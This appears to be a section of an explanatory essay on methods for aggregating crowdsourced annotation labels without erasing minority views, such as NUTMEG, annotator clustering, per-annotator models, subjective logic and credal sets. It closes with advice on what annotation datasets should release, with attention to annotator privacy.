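One way to keep the differences between people is to let different groups have different right answers. In an early attempt, *Learning from Crowds in the Presence of Schools of Thought*, Tian and Zhu (2012) tried to find the groups from the answers alone. They had 402 online workers do the same nine tasks, such as picking out the photographs that contained sky, counting objects and choosing the most beautiful images.

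For each task, their method converts the distance between two workers' answers into a probability that the two belong to the same school of thought. Adding up these probabilities for one worker gives the expected size of that worker's school. The method then looks for a reliability score for each worker and a clarity score for each task such that

school size ≈ reliability × clarity.

The schools were often easy to interpret. Many workers didn't count the view of space from the Moon as sky. In one counting task, the picture contained 65 small human-shaped drawings, and a small group answered zero, presumably because they didn't count drawings as humans. For the beauty tasks, nearly everyone had their own answer and the schools almost disappeared.

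But the formula makes reliability proportional to the size of a person's school. Someone whose school contains 40% of workers on every task would get two thirds of the reliability of someone whose school contains 60%. The method always ranks the people who answered 65 above those who answered zero, which Tian and Zhu present as an advantage. This ranking helped them recover the intended counts, but it means the method finds minority views and then rates the people who hold them as less reliable. The method also needs every worker to do every task, which is rare in large datasets.

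*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) gives each item a separate true label for each group, so that a group isn't penalised for being small. It assumes that an annotator either reports their own group's label or "spams", answering from a personal pattern that ignores the item, and it estimates how often each person spams. Someone who always disagrees with the majority but agrees with their own group can therefore be rated as never spamming.

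The researchers tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in one group and 20% in the other, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed more, Dawid–Skene and similar methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, an older model based on the assumption that each item has one true label. The test favoured NUTMEG because the simulated annotators' behaviour matched its assumptions exactly.

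Recovering a small group's labels takes many labels per item. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover 92% of its true labels. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item recovered less than that. The main reason is that random sampling often misses a small group. If five annotators are drawn at random from a pool that is 10% minority, about 59% of items will have no label from that group. Ivey and colleagues therefore recommend recruiting enough people from each group instead of collecting more labels overall.

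Ivey and colleagues also tried NUTMEG on real ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping people by gender, age, race or education. They trained models on the resulting labels and tested how well the models predicted the answers of new people from the same groups. For politeness, NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than majority votes, MACE or the original unaggregated labels. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. Ivey and colleagues suggest that people did disagree about what was offensive, but that their disagreements didn't follow demographic groups. Some people, for instance, objected to an encouraging message because it contained a swear word.

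NUTMEG still loses some differences between people because it assumes that everyone in a group would give the same answer if they tried. A woman who disagrees with most other women on an item therefore counts as having spammed on that item, as does someone who was torn and picked the less popular answer. Someone also has to choose the groups beforehand, and if they choose the wrong ones, most real disagreement ends up in the spam estimates.

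Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (*Beyond Majority Voting*, 2026) infer groups from people's answers without requiring everyone to label every item. For each pair of annotators, they calculate Cohen's kappa on the items both have labelled. They then sort annotators into clusters whose members tend to agree, take a majority vote within each cluster, and train a model to predict each cluster's label.

The study used 40 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech in 18 languages. In 25 of these, the same few people had labelled everything, so each person became a cluster of one. On the other 15, the study compared sets of models trained on clusters with sets trained on individual annotators and with a single model trained on majority labels. The cluster models beat the individual models in 11 of the 15 datasets and beat the majority-label model in 11.

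The size of the improvement over majority labels is less convincing. The researchers report macro-F1, which averages a model's scores on each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones. The three largest gains were on datasets where the majority-label model scored 23.5, 26.5 and 47.4 out of 100. A program that gave every text the most common label would have scored about 23.7, 26.5 and 47.5. Those three models had probably learned nothing useful, so beating them is only weak evidence for clustering.

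Belay and colleagues also evaluate their method by comparing a majority vote of the clusters' predictions with the majority label. This doesn't measure what the paper's title describes, because a method that preserved minority views perfectly would get no credit for doing so. The number of clusters is also a practical choice. It normally equals the smallest number of labels that any item has, so a dataset with three labels per item gets three clusters regardless of how many different views its annotators hold.

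### One answer per person

There is no need to group annotators if a model can predict each person's answer. In 2022, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran popularised a design in which one network processes the text and produces a separate output for each annotator. The outputs all use what the network learns about language, but they can differ on any given text. A developer can still average them, but can also see which annotators the model predicts will object.

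In 2021, Gordon and colleagues proposed disagreement deconvolution, which tries to remove each annotator's own inconsistency before comparing annotators. It estimates the answer each annotator would give most often if asked repeatedly, and scores a model against those answers.

In the hand gesture example, using each person's usual answer makes the two crowds look different. Case A, where everyone is certain, still splits 60/40, while case B, where everyone leans slightly towards "friendly", becomes 100/0. But the 100/0 split hides the doubt in case B, so the usual answers are best kept alongside an estimate of how often people depart from them.

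Jury learning (2022) predicts how individual annotators would label a new item, then combines the predictions for a chosen "jury" of them. A developer might want a jury that matches the population, or one with more of the people a comment targets. If seven of twelve jurors came from the group that sees the gesture as an insult, the verdict would be "insulting". The method still averages views into one label, but someone has to decide openly whose views count. In a majority vote, that depends on who signed up to annotate. According to Belay and colleagues, jury learning needs personal details about annotators, such as race, politics and religiosity.

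Later work has mostly tried to make person-level models more efficient. Belay and colleagues describe a 2024 method that combines each text with a learned set of numbers representing the annotator, so the network doesn't need a separate output for each person. The difficulty is that some annotators label too few texts to reveal much about their views. The 82 annotators of GoEmotions, a well-known collection of comments labelled for emotion, each labelled between three and about 4,800 comments. One hate speech dataset had more than 8,000 annotators.

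A model of particular annotators also may not predict other people well. Ivey and colleagues tested their politeness models on annotators who weren't in the training data. A network with one output per annotator, averaged within each group, did worse than one trained on NUTMEG's group labels. Kurniawan and colleagues had earlier found that training on individual labels or vote shares worked best, but they scored predictions of the overall split. The best way to combine labels depends partly on whether a model has to predict the same annotators, new members of known groups or a whole crowd.

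### Three photographs, four methods

The differences are easier to see using the ten people from the Dawid–Skene example and three of their photographs. Ana, one of the four people in the smaller group, agrees with the larger group on the third photograph.

| | Photograph 1 | Photograph 2 | Photograph 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers from the six | 6 friendly | 6 friendly | 6 insulting |
| Answers from the four | 4 friendly | 4 insulting | 3 friendly, Ana insulting |
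| Vote share for "friendly" | 100% | 60% | 30% |
| Dawid–Skene | friendly, near certainty | friendly, near certainty | insulting, near certainty |
| Group model, with groups given | friendly for both | friendly for the six, insulting for the four | insulting for the six, friendly for the four |
| Person-level model, with enough data | friendly for all ten | friendly for six people, insulting for four | insulting for seven people, friendly for three |

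Vote shares show that people disagreed about photographs 2 and 3, but not that the sides were made up of the same people both times, except for Ana. Dawid–Skene shows no disagreement. The group model shows who disagreed with whom, but treats Ana's answer to photograph 3 as noise. Only the method in the last row can represent her individual answer.

Even that row doesn't show how sure she was. She might be convinced that the gesture in photograph 3 is an insult, or she might have been torn and would answer "friendly" tomorrow. In either case, a person-level model could give a 50% probability that she would answer "insulting" if it was trained on too few similar photographs to predict her answer. To find out, someone has to ask her how sure she is, or ask her to label the photograph again, and store the result in the dataset.

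### Labels that carry doubt

*Subjective Logic Encodings* replaces each annotator's label with an opinion, which consists of an amount of belief in each category and an amount of uncertainty that together add up to 1. With two categories, the probability of each is the belief in it plus half the uncertainty. A person who is 60% sure of "friendly" could have a belief of 0.2 in "friendly", none in "insulting" and an uncertainty of 0.8, because 0.2 + 0.8 / 2 = 0.6.

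The method can also give less weight to annotators who seem unreliable. It multiplies each annotator's beliefs by their reliability and moves the remainder into uncertainty. Someone who is certain of "friendly" but has a reliability of 0.7 ends up with a belief of 0.7 and an uncertainty of 0.3.

As long as the opinions remain separate, they distinguish a confident minority from a hesitant one. Problems return when the method combines them. Its rule for doing so treats each opinion as new evidence about the same underlying answer. An opinion with belief b in a category and uncertainty u contributes 2b/u units of evidence, and these add up across people. The combined probability of "friendly" is

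(F + 1) / (F + I + 2),

where F and I are the total evidence for "friendly" and "insulting".

Suppose the hundred people in case B each report being 60% sure of "friendly". Each contributes 2 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.5 units, so F is 50 and I is 0. The combined probability is 51 / 52, or about 98%. This is far too confident, because each person was hesitant and they all looked at the same photograph.

Discounting can also bring back the Dawid–Skene problem. *Subjective Logic Encodings* mentions average agreement with other annotators as a simple measure of reliability. Suppose someone uses the estimates from the ten-person example, 0.99 for the six and 0.70 for the four. On the photograph that splits them, each of the six contributes 2 × 0.99 / 0.01 = 198 units of evidence and each of the four contributes 2 × 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 4.7. The combined probability of "friendly" is again about 98%, even though the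 four were just as sure as the six. But if everyone is certain and nobody is discounted, the method gives the ordinary vote share.

Its results are promising on simulated data and mixed on real data. In simulations with ten annotators and varying levels of confidence, its combined labels were much closer than vote shares to the true probabilities, with an average divergence of 0.14 compared with 0.30. But the simulation gave each item one true set of probabilities, which annotators then distorted, and it included no groups with different views. With real annotators, the results depended on the task. For sentences about medical causes and treatments, models trained on these labels matched people's answers slightly better than models trained on vote shares (0.120 compared with 0.127). For pairs of sentences in which one may follow from the other, they did slightly worse (0.361 compared with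 0.344).

Another option is to keep the annotators' opinions separate. Venkatesh and colleagues use a credal set, which contains each annotator's distribution and every possible mixture of those distributions. Its width is the largest average distance between any two annotators. For the gesture, the width is 1 in case A, 0 in case B and 0.75 in case C, which mixes doubt with disagreement.

If annotators may be unsure and give only one label per item, the rate at which two of them disagree is only an upper limit on how much they differ, so it doesn't help distinguish doubt from a real difference between them. Venkatesh and colleagues accept an upper limit because their aim is safety, and overestimating disagreement makes a system more cautious.

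By one calculation, about 375 items are enough to estimate the disagreement between the two most different of ten annotators to within ten percentage points, as long as all ten label each of those items. A project could therefore have everyone label a shared sample and divide up the rest, which takes far less work than having all ten label the whole dataset.

Their work also shows the minimum disagreement that any single set of labels must produce. If two groups differ on 30% of photographs, each label on those photographs will be wrong according to at least one group. The two groups' error rates must then add up to at least 30%, so at least one group will disagree with 15% or more of the labels. Dawid–Skene produces labels that the group of six agrees with almost entirely, while the group of four disagrees with nearly 30% of them.

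Venkatesh and colleagues propose training a model to do as well as possible for whichever annotator it currently serves worst. On the contested gesture, with the usual cross-entropy loss, that means giving "friendly" a probability of 50%, since anything higher would be worse for the people who see an insult. The model would also give 50% if 99 people saw a greeting and one saw an insult, because a credal set includes every view but doesn't record how many people hold it. One careless annotator can also make the set as wide as possible. The published tests check the mathematics on simulated labellers, so they don't show how often this would happen in practice.

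### Is it a minority view or a spammer?

Keeping every annotator's labels also keeps the bad ones. Annotators who click at random disagree with the majority, as do those with unusual opinions. A project that can't tell the two groups apart might train its model on noise while trying to preserve real differences of opinion.

With enough data, annotators who click at random can be distinguished from those who hold a minority view. In the ten-person example, members of the smaller group agree with one another on nearly every photograph. Someone who clicks at random between two answers would agree with any of them about half the time, and would have about a one in 5,000 chance of matching a given member on at least 18 of 20 photographs. A shared sample of 20 photographs would therefore be enough to identify most random clickers without excluding the minority.

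Someone who always clicks "insulting" is harder to catch by consistency alone, since they would repeat every answer and agree with anyone else who did the same. Cohen's kappa helps because it corrects for chance agreement. If two people each click "insulting" for a random 90% of photographs, they agree 82% of the time but have an expected kappa of zero. Including some photographs that nobody in any group would find insulting also helps catch people who always click it.

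In Ivey and colleagues' simulations, raising the share of spam from 0 to 25% reduced accuracy for the minority's labels by about four percentage points on average, so a group model can tolerate a fair amount of spam. The model overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was rare, and underestimated it when disagreement was very common. A person whose views nobody else in the pool shares is the hardest case, because only their own repeated answers could show that they meant what they said.

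Small samples make individual rates hard to estimate, even when everyone labels honestly. Suppose people mark 30% of comments as toxic on average, and individuals' true rates typically vary by about ten percentage points around that. Someone who labels 20 comments and marks half of them toxic might be strict, or might have been given nastier comments or had an unusual run. Chance alone would shift their result by about ten points. The usual solution is to average the person's rate with the group's, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Here they are about equally reliable, so the estimate is about 40%.

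Pulling people's estimates towards the group average makes them more accurate overall, but it is still a kind of averaging. Estimates for people with few labels move closer to everyone else's, and those for people with the most unusual views move furthest. Publishing the uncertainty of each estimate would help keep readers from mistaking missing data for a moderate opinion.

Clustering has a related weakness, because it will find groups even when annotators differ only by chance. For example, 11 annotators might share the same views and make mistakes at the same rate, so that any two of them agree on 70% of items in the long run. If each pair shares only 20 items, the observed agreement across the 55 pairs would typically range from about 50% to 90%. An algorithm that has to produce three clusters will group annotators who agreed on 90% of their shared items and separate those who agreed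 on 50%, and the result will look like three groups with different views.

A simple check is to form the clusters using half of the items and see whether their members still agree more with each other than with other annotators on the other half. This extra agreement will disappear if the clusters arose by chance and should persist if they are real, although two annotators who labeled very few of the same items may not provide enough evidence either way. The same check works for groups based on age or gender, and it might have shown in advance that demographic groups wouldn't help one project with offensiveness.

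### What should a dataset release?

All of these methods need each annotator's labels, not just the vote share. Belay and colleagues note that datasets with such labels are still scarce, particularly outside English, although their own experiments needed no personal information beyond anonymous ID numbers.

Keeping the differences between people requires at least a table with one row per answer and columns for the item, the annotator and the label. Passonneau and Carpenter used this layout. It works even when annotators skip items or label the same item more than once. Researchers can calculate majority labels, vote shares, Dawid–Skene estimates or clusters from the table, but they can't reconstruct the table from those results.

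A few additions would make it possible to separate doubt from disagreement:

- a shared sample of items that as many annotators as possible have labelled;
- second answers from the same people on some of those items, in their own rows and with dates;
- any confidence ratings or probabilities, exactly as people gave them;
- the wording of the question, the list of possible answers, and what the instructions told people to do when unsure;
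- the answers of anyone whom the project excluded as unreliable, with the reason.

Many projects exclude annotators who disagree too often with the rest. If the dataset omits their answers, later researchers can't check whether they were spammers or held a minority view.

Privacy is the best argument for releasing less annotator data. Ivey and colleagues acknowledge that their method could encourage projects to collect more personal data, though they think the benefits outweigh the risk. Removing names isn't always enough, because a few hundred judgments about religion, sex or politics can reveal a lot about a person, and adding their age, race and education might identify them in a pool of 80 people who work for the same company.

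For most purposes, a project can avoid the most serious privacy risks by giving each person a random ID that is used for only one dataset and never linked to their account on the labelling platform. It can leave out personal details, publish them in broad categories, or give them only to researchers who agree to conditions. It should also tell annotators before they start that their individual answers will be public. If even random IDs are too risky, the project could publish how often people changed their answers on each item, which would be enough to tell case A from case B.
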